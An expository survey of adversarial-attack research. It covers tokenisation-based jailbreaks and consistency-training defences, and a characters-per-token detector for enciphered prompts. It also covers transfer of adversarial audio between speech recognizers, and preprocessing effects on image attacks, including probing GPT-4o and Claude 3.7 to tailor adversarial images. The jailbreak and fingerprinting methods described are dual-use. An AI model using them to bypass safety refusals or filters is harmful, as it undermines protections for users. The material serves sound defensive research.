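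Training on correctly spelled text with varied splits targets re-segmentation more directly. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), models trained on random splits handled unusual splits better, though accuracy still fell as the number of splits rose. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3 8B on English science questions, with up to 30 differently split copies of each. Averaged over all the languages, accuracy on randomly split questions rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. But accuracy with the usual split also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, and the share lost to random splits stayed at about 8.6%. Training on 30 identical copies with the usual split raised accuracy on random splits to 73.7%, so most of the gain came from extra training and only about a point from the varied splits.

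In November 2026 Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, reported much larger effects from *consistency training*, which rewards a model for behaving the same way however its input is split. They start with two copies of a language model and freeze one. The frozen copy receives a prompt with the usual split and writes a response. The other copy receives the same prompt with the usual split and with eight random ones. For each version, a number d measures how far its next-token probabilities along that response differ from those of the frozen copy. Training then minimises

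loss = (d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3,

where d₀ is the difference for the usual split, and d₁ and d₂ are the two largest differences among the eight random splits. The first term keeps the model's ordinary behaviour roughly as it was, while the other two correct it where it strays furthest. The response always keeps its usual tokens. When the researchers trained a model to predict heavily split responses as well, 42% of the tokens it wrote were no longer the usual ones.

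The training was meant to stop unusual splits from making a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. On OLMo-2 7B, a search for such splits succeeded for 40% of harmful requests before training and 2% afterwards. This attack requires control of the token numbers, which someone who can only send text does not have. The protection also carried over to misspellings, although the training included none, and this result is more relevant to text filters. Eight random character changes raised the untrained model's rate of unsafe answers from zero to 19.5%, while the two trained versions tested stayed at or below 1%.

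This worked only when the training mix included harmful prompts, which made up just over a quarter of it. After training on harmless prompts alone, the search still succeeded 31.5% of the time, and misspellings led to unsafe answers 26.5% of the time, more than without any training. A filter developer would therefore need examples of what the filter should catch, not just a large supply of ordinary text.

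Consistency training also has drawbacks. OLMo-2's scores fell by about four percentage points on exam questions and three on school maths, and the smaller Llama-3.2 3B fell 22 points on a test of following instructions. The success rate of a different attack, which adds a string of text to the request, rose from 65.5% to 81.6% against OLMo-2. Another version of the training lowered that rate, but Llama's score on exam questions fell by 29 points. The study covers models that do their own refusing, so the filter and the reader are the same model. A separate spam filter could also be trained to give the same verdict for every split of a message, and its performance might fall less because it does not have to write anything.

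### Counting characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses the tokenizer to detect enciphered text. BPE has long tokens only for strings that were frequent in its training text, so enciphered text breaks into short ones. In the paper's example, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a cipher that shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, so the average drops from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. The method flags any text whose average falls below a threshold. It adds almost no computation, since a language model has to tokenize its input anyway.

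They tested it on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, including reversed and binary text. The best threshold was between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer, and the method separated plain from encoded prompts with at least 99.7% accuracy. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens.

The method is much less suited to lightly altered messages. A message of 120 characters might take 26 tokens, or 4.6 characters per token. If a misspelling adds two tokens, the average drops to 4.3, still far above the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking a few tokens at a time to find an encoded passage inside normal text. But five tokens can easily cover only an unfamiliar surname, a web address or a scrap of code, which tend to break into short tokens as a cipher does.

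The method can also wrongly flag ordinary Chinese and Arabic text, which has few characters per token. To fix this, the researchers add GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits one Chinese character into several tokens. They decode each token separately, add up the lengths of the decoded strings and divide by the length of the original text. The result is 1 for plain English and more than 1 for Chinese or Arabic, so the system can recognise Chinese and Arabic text and exempt it from the threshold. The researchers did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic, which might go unflagged because of this exemption.

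Turkish poses a different problem because it uses the Latin alphabet but has long words with many endings. Based on figures from Altıntaş and colleagues, a Llama-3.2 token covers about 2.7 bytes of Turkish and 3.5 of English, so ordinary Turkish is closer to the threshold than English.

Even in English, an accuracy of 99.7% would produce many false alarms if encoded messages are rare. Suppose one message in a thousand is encoded, and 0.3% of ordinary messages fall below the threshold. About three of every four flagged messages would be ordinary. Sending flagged messages to a slower, more careful filter would be better than blocking them.

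## Why attacks on speech recognition rarely carried over, and what changed

In 2020, *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, found that adversarial recordings made with gradients almost never carried over from one speech recognizer to another, even between two copies trained on the same data with the same settings and random seed. Preprocessing was an obvious possible cause, because many recognizers convert sound into a fixed set of features before it reaches the network.

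These failures concern *targeted* attacks, which must make the recognizer output a phrase the attacker chose, such as "open the door". An *untargeted* attack only has to make the transcript wrong, which is much easier. Researchers usually measure its effect by the *word error rate*, which is the number of words the recognizer adds, leaves out or replaces, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the recognizer adds many words.

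### From sound to text

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second. The recognizer cuts it into short overlapping frames, usually of 20 milliseconds, or 320 numbers each. Many systems then summarise each frame as *mel-frequency cepstral coefficients* (MFCC), in four steps:

1. A Fourier transform measures how strong each frequency is in the frame.
2. A mel filter adjusts the result to human hearing, which separates low frequencies more finely than high ones.
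3. A logarithm compresses the differences in strength, since people also perceive loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale.
4. A cosine transform rewrites the result as a sum of simple waves, and the system keeps only the waves that carry most of the information.

The mel scale in the second step converts a frequency of f hertz into

2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700).

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hertz covers 521 units on this scale, while going from 7,000 to 8,000 covers only 138.

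Engineers wrote these formulas by hand, and training does not change them. The steps discard information, including the exact timing of each sound wave within the frame. Two recordings that sound quite different can therefore have nearly the same MFCC features, which is the approximate invariance described in the first section.

The network assigns a character or a blank to each frame. For "hello" it might produce "hheel-llo", which becomes "hello" after the recognizer merges repeated letters and then drops the blank. Many systems also search for a likely sequence of words at this stage. A targeted attack has to control this whole chain of outputs.

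### Five identical recognizers

In 2022 Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tried to find out which part of the pipeline was blocking transfer. They began with DeepSpeech, a recognizer that many attack studies use, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they removed. So they built a much simpler one, with about 250,000 parameters, to recognize one-second recordings of the words "one" to "nine". They trained five copies with the same data, settings and random seed, and the copies averaged 95% accuracy. (Small irregularities in the computation presumably made them differ.)

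The researchers altered recordings to make one copy hear a different number, and kept only versions about which that copy was more than 99% confident. They then sent these to the other four copies. The test used 4,050 adversarial recordings, but many were successive versions of the same recording, saved every 50 steps, so there were far fewer independent trials. Next they changed one component at a time, trained five new copies and repeated the attack:

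| Change to the recognizer or its task | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 42% |
| MFCC replaced with trainable layers | 60% |
| Recurrent network replaced with a convolutional layer | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| Vocabulary raised from 9 words to 30 | 19% |
| Four words in a row instead of one | 4% |
| Images of handwritten digits fed in as if they were sound | 19% |

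Removing the recurrent network, which has a running memory like the LSTMs in the text experiments, raised the transfer rate by 46 points. Switching the output to a single label raised it by 57, and removing the MFCC preprocessing raised it by 18. Preprocessing therefore mattered, but less than the recurrent network and the form of the output.

If each word transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer 3% of the time (0.42⁴), close to the observed 4%. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two in a million. The real rate would depend on how strongly the words' successes are linked, but long targets alone could explain rates near zero. Part of the drop with 30 words occurred because the copies agreed with one another less often even on unaltered recordings (87% of the time, compared with 92% in the control).

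All five copies in the control used the same MFCC step, so the experiment tests the effect of having this preprocessing but does not directly test a mismatch between two pipelines. If anything, removing MFCC increased the mismatch, because each copy then had to learn its own way of extracting features, and transfer still rose. The learned layers were probably similar, though, since the copies shared everything else. A direct test of mismatch would try recordings made to fool a model with MFCC on a model without it, which the study does not include.

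Abdullah and colleagues think that MFCC smooths the features, which helps the network learn boundaries that are harder to attack. Their evidence is indirect. As the attack ran longer, the transfer rate hardly changed with MFCC but fell without it, from 65% after 50 steps to 57% after 500, presumably because the attack was overfitting to one copy. This suggests that overfitting is worse without MFCC, but it does not explain why transfer was higher without MFCC at every stage.

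The toy recognizer is also very different from a real one. The recurrent network mattered a great deal in the small model, but when the researchers trained larger recognizers without one on about 1,000 hours of speech, still none of the adversarial recordings transferred.

### Attacks on the sound features

Some attacks did transfer between commercial recognizers at the time, using signal processing rather than gradients. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, split a recording into its component frequencies, removed those below a certain strength, and recombined the rest. They adjusted the cut-off until the recognizer made a mistake, such as transcribing "no evil" as "Kenansville". This took at most 15 queries.

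In the researchers' main test, the method could make each of five recognizers, including two from Google and one from Facebook, get at least 85% of single words wrong while the sound remained comprehensible. They argue that such attacks transfer because the stages before the network are similar in most systems. However, they estimated transfer indirectly. They counted an altered word as transferable if its distortion was at least the average needed to fool the second recognizer, but did not test the word on that recognizer.

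*Attacks as Defenses* (2022) gives more direct evidence. It describes a related attack that removes weak frequencies, clips the signal and adds noise to make audio CAPTCHAs. Transfer rates between the Microsoft, Google, IBM and Wit.ai services ranged from 31% to 97%, averaged 74%, and depended heavily on the target. Recordings made for the other services fooled IBM's recognizer 96–97% of the time, but Microsoft's only 31–54%.

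Shared preprocessing may not explain why these rates are higher than the 0% for gradient attacks. The signal-processing attacks were untargeted, which would have made transfer easier anyway. They also remove weak frequencies from the recording itself, so a recognizer that depends on those frequencies will make mistakes whether or not it uses MFCC.

Another kind of signal-processing attack exploits the features more directly. It alters a spoken command so that people hear only noise, but keeps the features close enough to the original that the recognizer still transcribes the command. Because the attack relies on a difference between human hearing and the recognizer's features, it should work on any recognizer whose features discard the same information. As of 2022, though, no such attack could produce a chosen text from a recording that still sounded like clean speech.

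### Self-supervised recognizers

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, showed that targeted gradient attacks could transfer between *self-supervised* recognizers, such as Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. These models first train on large amounts of speech without transcripts, learning to predict hidden parts of a recording, or a simplified code for them, from the rest. They then learn to transcribe from a smaller set of labelled recordings. They learn their own features from raw sound instead of using MFCCs, and they have no recurrent network.

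The researchers altered 85 recordings, each three to seven seconds long, so that speech recognition models would transcribe them as unrelated sentences. They used Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT together as surrogates, and a third model to decide when to stop. The added noise was faint, at about a thousandth of the speech's power. They scored each attack as one minus the word error rate against the target sentence, so a partly correct transcription earned partial credit.

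On six other self-supervised recognizers trained on similar recordings, the scores were between 50% and 81%. Two trained on different recordings scored 20% and 22%. Four recognizers without self-supervised pretraining scored 6–8%, although their transcripts of the noisy audio were still 63–91% wrong compared with the original speech. Because the same noise could ruin a transcript without producing the attacker's sentence, targeted and untargeted rates should not be mixed.

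The missing MFCC step cannot be the main reason for the change. Olivier and colleagues also trained versions of Wav2Vec2 without self-supervised pretraining, which used the same raw audio and the same kind of network, and attacks made on pretrained versions mostly failed against them. Because these versions were less accurate, the researchers compared models with similar error rates. Attacks from two large pretrained surrogates matched about 43% of the target characters on a pretrained model with an error rate of 11.1%. On a model without pretraining, with an error rate of 11.3%, they matched only 7–11%, which is below the roughly 15–20% that even unrelated sentences match.

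The researchers argue that a precise target requires many features that both models have learned. Ordinary training lets models learn different features, because many are good enough for transcription. Predicting hidden sound is more demanding and probably pushes separate models towards the same features. This is a version of the shared-cue account of transfer discussed earlier, but the researchers did not measure the overlap directly. They did show that an easier target transfers better. An attack that only had to add the word "But" to the start of the transcript transferred 18% of the time between five small recognizers without self-supervised pretraining.

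*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator to add noise to live speech, guided by a language model's prediction of the next words. The noise raised the word error rate of the surrogate model, Wav2Vec2, from 2% to 36%, and it raised HuBERT's to 19%. It barely affected OpenAI's Whisper, which uses different preprocessing and stayed within about 1.5 points of its usual 4%.

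Xie and colleagues list three possible reasons why an attack fails to carry over between Whisper and models such as Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, but their experiment cannot separate them. The first is preprocessing. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT take raw sound, while Whisper receives a log-mel spectrogram, which is roughly MFCC without the last step. Whisper also uses the surrounding words to correct doubtful sounds as it produces a transcript, and it was trained on 680,000 hours of labelled speech.

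### From recognizers to speech tokenizers

Other attacks do reach Whisper from quite different surrogates. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, started from existing attacks on the older recognizer DeepSpeech2 and added a second goal. The altered recording should also resemble a real recording of the target sentence in the early layers of a speech model. The total loss is

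L = L_attack + β × (1 − cos(E(x′), E(x_t))),

where x′ is the altered recording, x_t is the real recording of the target sentence, E gives the early-layer representation, cos measures how closely two representations align, and β sets the weight of the second goal.

With the best-known of the three attacks tested, the success rate rose from 29.5% to 60% on Whisper, from 26% to 62% on iFlytek's recognizer, and from 12.5% to 38.5% on Alibaba's. Early layers worked better than later ones, probably because later layers depend more on how a particular model was trained. These results are untargeted, since an attack succeeded if it only made more than half of the characters in the transcript wrong. The recordings were also very noisy, with an estimated quality of 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the second goal hardly changed the amount of noise in this case, so louder noise does not explain the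 improvement.

*Time Shuffle*, by Deng, Ye and colleagues, looked for shared features in another way. It cut each phoneme (a single speech sound) into three pieces and shuffled the pieces within the phoneme. People could no longer understand the result, but two of the three recognizers tested still got 76–80% of the words right, so recognizers evidently rely on very short stretches of sound. Attacks transferred about 23% better when they also had to work on shuffled versions of a recording. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) instead alters learned speech features and turns them back into sound. The resulting recordings transferred from Whisper to recognizers of other designs.

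The newest targets are *speech tokenizers*, which turn sound into units that a language model can process. Like text tokenizers, many of them produce tokens from a fixed vocabulary. But they choose the tokens using a neural network, and small changes in the sound can push the network's output across the boundary between two tokens.

In November 2026 Zhang, Mi and colleagues, in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked these tokenizers without using any transcript. They combined a speech tokenizer, HuBERT, part of Whisper and plain MFCC features as surrogates. The attack changes a recording so that each surrogate's representation moves as far as possible from the original, and it tries to hide the noise where louder speech masks it. These are the word error rates for English recordings of a single speaker, in percent:

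| Recognizer | Unaltered | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4 | 2.6 | 27.4 |
| VibeVoice | 2.2 | 2.7 | 63.6 |
| iFlytek | 3.6 | 3.8 | 49.6 |
| Doubao | 3.5 | 3.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 2.2 | 6.7 | 46.1 |

None of the five models was a surrogate. The random noise was slightly louder than the attack, so loudness cannot explain the damage. Language models that take speech directly were vulnerable too, and Qwen2-Audio's word error rate rose from 3% to 97%.

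Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to a "Mel-input bottleneck" that the surrogates share. HuBERT takes raw sound, so this cannot be the whole explanation. They also found that the surrogates' gradients partly point the same way. HuBERT's word error rate was 192% under the full attack, 155% under a single shared direction, and only 26% under the rest of the attack. Because HuBERT was itself a surrogate, this shows that the surrogates agree with each other more than it shows that they agree with an unknown target.

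An attacker can combine surrogate speech recognizers with different preprocessing in a single gradient, because every recognizer starts from the same recording. MFCC and mel features are smooth functions of the sound for most purposes, so the attacker can trace the gradient back through them to that recording. This gives attacks on speech an advantage over attacks on text, where gradients from models with different tokenizers cannot be compared directly.

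The researchers also trained a more robust tokenizer, ROSETok, to give noisy speech the same representation as clean speech. On a task of understanding spoken commands, the score of a system using StableToken, an earlier noise-resistant tokenizer, fell from 96.7 to 35.0 under attack. With ROSETok the score fell from 93.0 to 62.4, and after further training on 2,000 attacked recordings it fell from 92.7 to 77.9. The defence is probably weaker than the last result suggests, because the test used the same attack as the training and ROSETok was not among the attacker's surrogates.

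### A defence for fine-tuned recognizers

Many organisations take a public recognizer, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. The private model normally has the same preprocessing as the public one and starts from the same weights, so the public model is an excellent surrogate for an attacker. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, October 2026) measured the risk with four public models, including two versions of Whisper, fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Untargeted attacks made on the public models raised the private models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. More fine-tuning hardly helped. In a separate Polish test, the error rate under attack was still about 82% after fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of new speech.

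TransferBreaker, their defence, adds adversarial recordings to the fine-tuning. Its loss is

L(clean) + 4 × L(altered) + 2.5 × D,

where the first two terms measure transcription errors on a clean recording and its altered version. D is the average squared difference between the private model's internal representation of the altered recording and the public model's representation of the clean one. About half of the altered recordings come from attacks on the public model alone. The others start from the public model's gradient and gradually bring in the private model's, so that they work against both.

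Averaged over all models and languages, TransferBreaker reduced the error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%. Standard adversarial training, which uses attacks on the private model itself, reduced it only to 42.8%. However, TransferBreaker raised the error rate on clean speech from 16.4% to 18.9%.

Those figures assume an attacker who does not know about the defence. An adaptive attacker could apply TransferBreaker to the same public model with other recordings and use the result as a surrogate. Nafez and colleagues tested this for three of the models in Polish and Portuguese. These are the average word error rates over those six cases, in percent:

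| Fine-tuning | Clean speech | Attack from the public model | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the public model only | 15.2 | 23.0 | 56.7 |
| Attacks on the public model plus standard adversarial training | 16.5 | 28.9 | 45.2 |
| TransferBreaker | 15.8 | 24.0 | 43.1 |

Training only against the public model protected best against attacks crafted on that model and worst against adaptive ones. TransferBreaker is a better compromise, but it beats the second method by only about two points against adaptive attackers. Adaptive attackers need neither the defender's recordings nor any queries to the private model, and they still cause almost three times as many errors as occur on clean speech.

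## Image classifiers behind unknown preprocessing

Query attacks adapt to unknown preprocessing but are less effective against it. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) put single preprocessing steps in front of an image classifier and found that the attacks then needed changes up to seven times larger to fool it.

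The classifier was ResNet-18, a standard network that takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. The researchers ran four attacks that use only the final label (the Boundary Attack and the later Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and QEBA), with 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 images. They scored each attack by the average size of the change it needed, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A smaller number means a stronger attack. The first number in each cell is for an attacker who ignores the preprocessing, and the second is for one who knows it:

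| Preprocessing | Boundary | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | QEBA (targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 19.1 |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 5.3 / 4.6 | 6.5 / 5.8 | 4.2 / 3.6 | 22.2 / 19.6 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 21.2 / 4.7 | 24.8 / 5.8 | 16.5 / 3.7 | 90.5 / 19.4 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, bicubic | 25.7 / 5.8 | 29.2 / 7.1 | 20.6 / 4.5 | 91.2 / 23.8 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, bilinear | 32.7 / 7.4 | 38.2 / 9.1 | 25.5 / 6.0 | 90.3 / 30.0 |

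Cropping caused an increase of only about 15%, while bilinear resizing of large images caused the sevenfold increase. JPEG compression at quality 60 raised HopSkipJump's figure from 3.6 to 9.2, and rounding pixel values to 4 bits raised it to 9.7.

### Wasted pixels

The cause is invariance. HopSkipJump works from an image close to the boundary between two labels. It adds small random changes u₁, …, u_B one at a time, records φ = +1 if the label becomes wrong and φ = −1 if it does not, and averages:

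direction = (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B) / B.

Changes that push towards the wrong label reinforce one another in this average. But if the pipeline discards a pixel, changing that pixel never affects φ, so its entry in the average is only noise. The attacker alters the pixel anyway, which makes the total change larger without helping the attack.

Cropping a 256 × 256 image to 224 × 224 keeps 50,176 of its 65,536 pixels and discards the other 15,360, or about 23%. If an attacker spreads a change of size 4 evenly over the whole image, 3.75 of its squared size of 16 falls on the discarded border. The remaining 12.25 corresponds to a change of size 3.5. For a change of 3.6 to reach the classifier, the attacker would need a total change of 3.6 × 256/224 ≈ 4.1, and HopSkipJump needed 4.2.

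The same calculation works for nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps about one pixel in 21. It gives 3.6 × 1024/224 ≈ 16.5, which matches the measured figure. Bilinear resizing weakens the attack more because it averages four neighbouring pixels, so random changes partly cancel out.

"Seven times less effective" also overstates what a person would notice, because the larger image has 21 times as many pixels over which to spread the change. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the average change per pixel is no bigger than without preprocessing, and with bilinear resizing it is only about one and a half times as big.

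Rounding also wastes queries, because an attacker learns nothing new from a query whose changes are all rounded away. With 4 bits, a pixel can take only 16 values, which are 17 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If an attacker changes a pixel from 34 to 40, the pipeline rounds it back to 34.

### Identifying the preprocessing

An attacker who knows that the target crops or resizes images can do that step first. They shrink the image to 224 × 224 pixels, which the target's pipeline then leaves alone, and run the attack on the small version. Afterwards they look for the full-size image z that

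minimises ‖z − x‖², subject to t(z) = x′,

where x is the original image, t is the preprocessing and x′ is the small adversarial image. For cropping, this just means putting the original border back. Resizing is a weighted average of pixels, so the problem has an exact solution there too. (Other attacks use the same freedom to change what the picture shows after shrinking.) JPEG compression and rounding don't allow this shortcut. Instead, the attacker applies the step to each random change before sending it, which concentrates the search on changes that survive.

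Knowledge of the preprocessing fully restored the attacks for cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, but not for bilinear resizing, where HopSkipJump still needed 6.0 instead of 3.6. For JPEG, HopSkipJump's figure fell from 9.2 to 1.5, lower than with no preprocessing, perhaps because compression had already pushed some images close to a wrong label. Chains of steps were harder to overcome. When the pipeline resized images from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropped them to 224 and rounded the values to 8 bits, knowing the chain reduced QEBA's figure only from 122.4 to 97.9. So the claim that informed attacks regain their full strength holds for some single steps but not for every realistic pipeline.

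An attacker can identify the preprocessing with few queries. The attacker first uses about 40 queries to find two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but receive different labels. Both are so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change could flip one of the labels. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels, and alters both images in ways that this step would erase. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before and the labels cannot change, but if it is wrong, at least one label will probably change. Repeating the test a few times rules out a coincidence.

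Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on public classifiers hosted by Hugging Face. They needed an average of 52 queries to identify a crop, 70 for a JPEG setting, and 49 for resizing if they considered only common sizes. Considering every size from 200 to 800 pixels raised the average to 632. That is an eighth of the queries they allowed for attacking one image, and the attacker has to identify the preprocessing only once. Extra queries did not make up for not knowing the preprocessing. On the two steps for which the researchers plotted progress, QEBA's results levelled off after about 10,000 queries and stayed worse without that knowledge.

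The method can only confirm a guess, so it would not identify an unusual preprocessing step that the attacker had not listed. Random preprocessing would also interfere, because labels near the decision boundary could change even when the guess was right.

### Preprocessing as a defence

Developers had tried preprocessing as a defense against adversarial images several years earlier. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five methods on ImageNet photographs. Three were ordinary: cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, and rounding pixel values to 3 bits. The fourth kept a random selection of pixels and reconstructed the smoothest image consistent with them. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilt the image from small patches of unaltered photographs.

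Averaging the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops gave the right label for 40–60% of adversarial images. The most one could expect was 76%, its accuracy on unaltered images. The best defences stopped 60% of attacks by someone who had the model's parameters but did not know about the defence, and 90% of transfer attacks, in which the surrogate was trained on ordinary images and the target on transformed ones. The 90% figure suggests that mismatched preprocessing blocks transfer, though the target's different training may account for part of the effect.

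In both tests the attacker was unaware of the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, removed that condition. Many of these transformations have no useful gradient. Rounding, for example, gives the same output for a range of inputs and then jumps. But a transformation g that is meant to preserve the picture must satisfy g(x) ≈ x, so an attacker can run the image through g as usual and then pretend, when computing the gradient, that g did nothing:

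∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Each step is slightly wrong, but many steps still lead to an adversarial example. For random transformations, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws. These two techniques reduced the accuracy of the strongest defence from Guo and colleagues to 0%.

One defence resized each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at random on a slightly larger black background. This allows 12,528 combinations of size and position, and the defence's inventors thought it "computationally impossible" to attack over so many. Their strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by averaging over samples of the combinations instead of trying them all.

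*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that explicitly averaging over the randomness was usually unnecessary. An ordinary gradient attack with suitable step sizes and enough steps succeeded 96–100% of the time against five published random defences. Each step uses a new random draw, so the attack averages over the randomness across steps. Against random resizing, it needed only 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack.

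More randomness does not solve the problem, because the classifier still has to recognise the transformed images. Developers therefore train it to give the same answer whatever the random draw. If they succeed completely, the transformation no longer affects the answer and cannot protect it either. Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off for a simple case with two classes, in which inputs are single numbers spread around −1 or +1 and the classifier checks the sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1. If its standard deviation is also 1 and the attacker can move an input by 0.5, their formulas give:

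| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Share of those still correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 82% |
| Random shift added | 71% | 86% |
| Threshold adjusted to the shift | 76% | 84% |
| Adjusted, with a majority vote over many draws | 84% | 82% |

The last column leaves out inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, and this is the only reason the defence appears to help in the second row. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. That share falls from 69% to 61% and returns to 69% only when the protection is gone.

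### Random resizing to improve transfer

Random resizing and padding proved more useful to attackers. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) built them into a gradient attack. At each step, the attack has a 50% chance of randomly resizing and padding the current image before it computes the gradient. This tends to remove changes that work only at one exact size and position, much as varied training images stop a classifier from memorising details.

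With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, random resizing raised the success rate from 20.8% to 53.8%. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, raised it to 78.9%. The attack still fooled the surrogate 99% of the time. Since the researchers had resized all the test images to 299 × 299 pixels beforehand, these gains probably came from less overfitting to the surrogate and had little to do with differences in preprocessing.

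In a second test, which did involve different preprocessing, the researchers used eight surrogates together to attack three leading defences from a 2017 competition. Adding random resizing to the momentum attack raised its success rate from 45.7% to 69.8% against a defence that itself used random resizing and padding. The rate also rose from 46.6% to 64.4% against a defence that combined JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming, so preparing for one kind of preprocessing helped against others. Against a neural network trained to remove adversarial noise, the rate rose only from 14.9% to 20.0%.

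Random resizing has since become a standard part of transfer attacks, but it doesn't always help. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) compared an ordinary surrogate with one trained on correctly labeled adversarial examples. On four ImageNet targets, random resizing raised the ordinary surrogate's average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% but lowered the adversarially trained surrogate's from 76.0% to 65.7%.

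As a possible explanation, Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing shifts the gradient away from the best direction for both surrogates, and that averaging out noise helps an adversarially trained model little because its gradient has little noise to begin with. The effect was smaller on the low-resolution images of CIFAR-10 and close to zero on the similar CIFAR-100. Whatever its cause, the ImageNet result matters for testing defences, because an attack that uses random resizing by default can make a defence look better than it is.

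### Transfer between different image pipelines

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* measures the effect of preprocessing on transfer directly by keeping the model the same and changing only the steps before it. It uses ArcFace, a face-recognition model, and 3,000 photographs of celebrities. Before ArcFace compares faces, another program finds the face and crops the picture around it. When the attacker and the target used the same cropping program, at least 99% of the altered photographs escaped recognition. With different programs, the rate ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the pair of programs and the attack.

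Attacks generally transferred between programs that cropped faces similarly, but the overlap between two crops only weakly predicted how much an attack's success rate fell. Altering the image could also shift the crop slightly, even with the same program, which noticeably weakened two of the three attacks tested. Designing the examples to work with several cropping programs at once raised one attack's success rate on the most resistant program from 66% to 90%.

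Changing the resizing method made almost no difference, except that one attack failed almost completely when the researchers optimised it with nearest-neighbour resizing. This is consistent with the large effect of resizing on query attacks, because those attackers ignored resizing, whereas these attacks accounted for it and only the method differed.

Two studies from 2026 report conflicting results on simple filters. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that work out where to click on a screenshot. JPEG compression and blurring, which the attack was not designed to withstand, cut its success rate to between 13% and 21%, and to under 5% when the attacker wanted a particular wrong location. The filters lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary screenshots by up to five percentage points. Without any filter, 17% of the untargeted examples transferred between two models in one direction and 39%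 in the other.

*Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) reports that 14 filter settings changed, on average, fewer than 0.3% of a small classifier's answers to adversarial images, while reducing its accuracy on normal images by 24 points. That result needs independent confirmation. The study also found 100% transfer in both directions between two different networks at every attack strength, far above the rates in the other experiments here. The filter test capped adversarial changes at 0.001. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness level, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase it.

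The clearest recent evidence on commercial systems comes from *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), which studied language models that accept images. These models typically cut a picture into square patches and turn each patch into a token. The researchers asked the models to count the cells in a 6 × 6 grid of coloured squares. If the side of each square is an exact multiple of the patch size, no patch contains an edge between squares, so the model tends to miscount. Claude 3.7's accuracy dropped when the squares were 28, 42, 56, 70 or 84 pixels wide, which suggests that its patches are 14 pixels wide.

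GPT-4o showed no such pattern, because it first resizes every image to a fixed size S. The researchers recovered the pattern by placing the grid in the corner of a black canvas of width L. The drops should then occur at multiples of

T = P × L / S,

where P is the patch size. With L = 448 they came every 14 pixels, so S/P = 32. A further test compared GPT-4o's answers to images resized in advance to several candidate sizes and pointed to S = 512, which gives P = 16. The full procedure took about 48,000 queries, far more than for the classifiers above, but a version with a sixth as many would cost only about $10–50.

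They then made adversarial images on three surrogates, minimising

L(target's pipeline) − 0.5 × L(other pipeline),

where L is low when the surrogates give the label the attacker wants. This looks for an image that works after one model's preprocessing and fails after the other's. These are the success rates in percent on 1,000 images:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pipelines unknown | 78.5 | 13.5 |
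| Aimed at GPT-4o | 86.5 | 4.5 |
| Aimed at Claude 3.7 | 62.5 | 18.5 |

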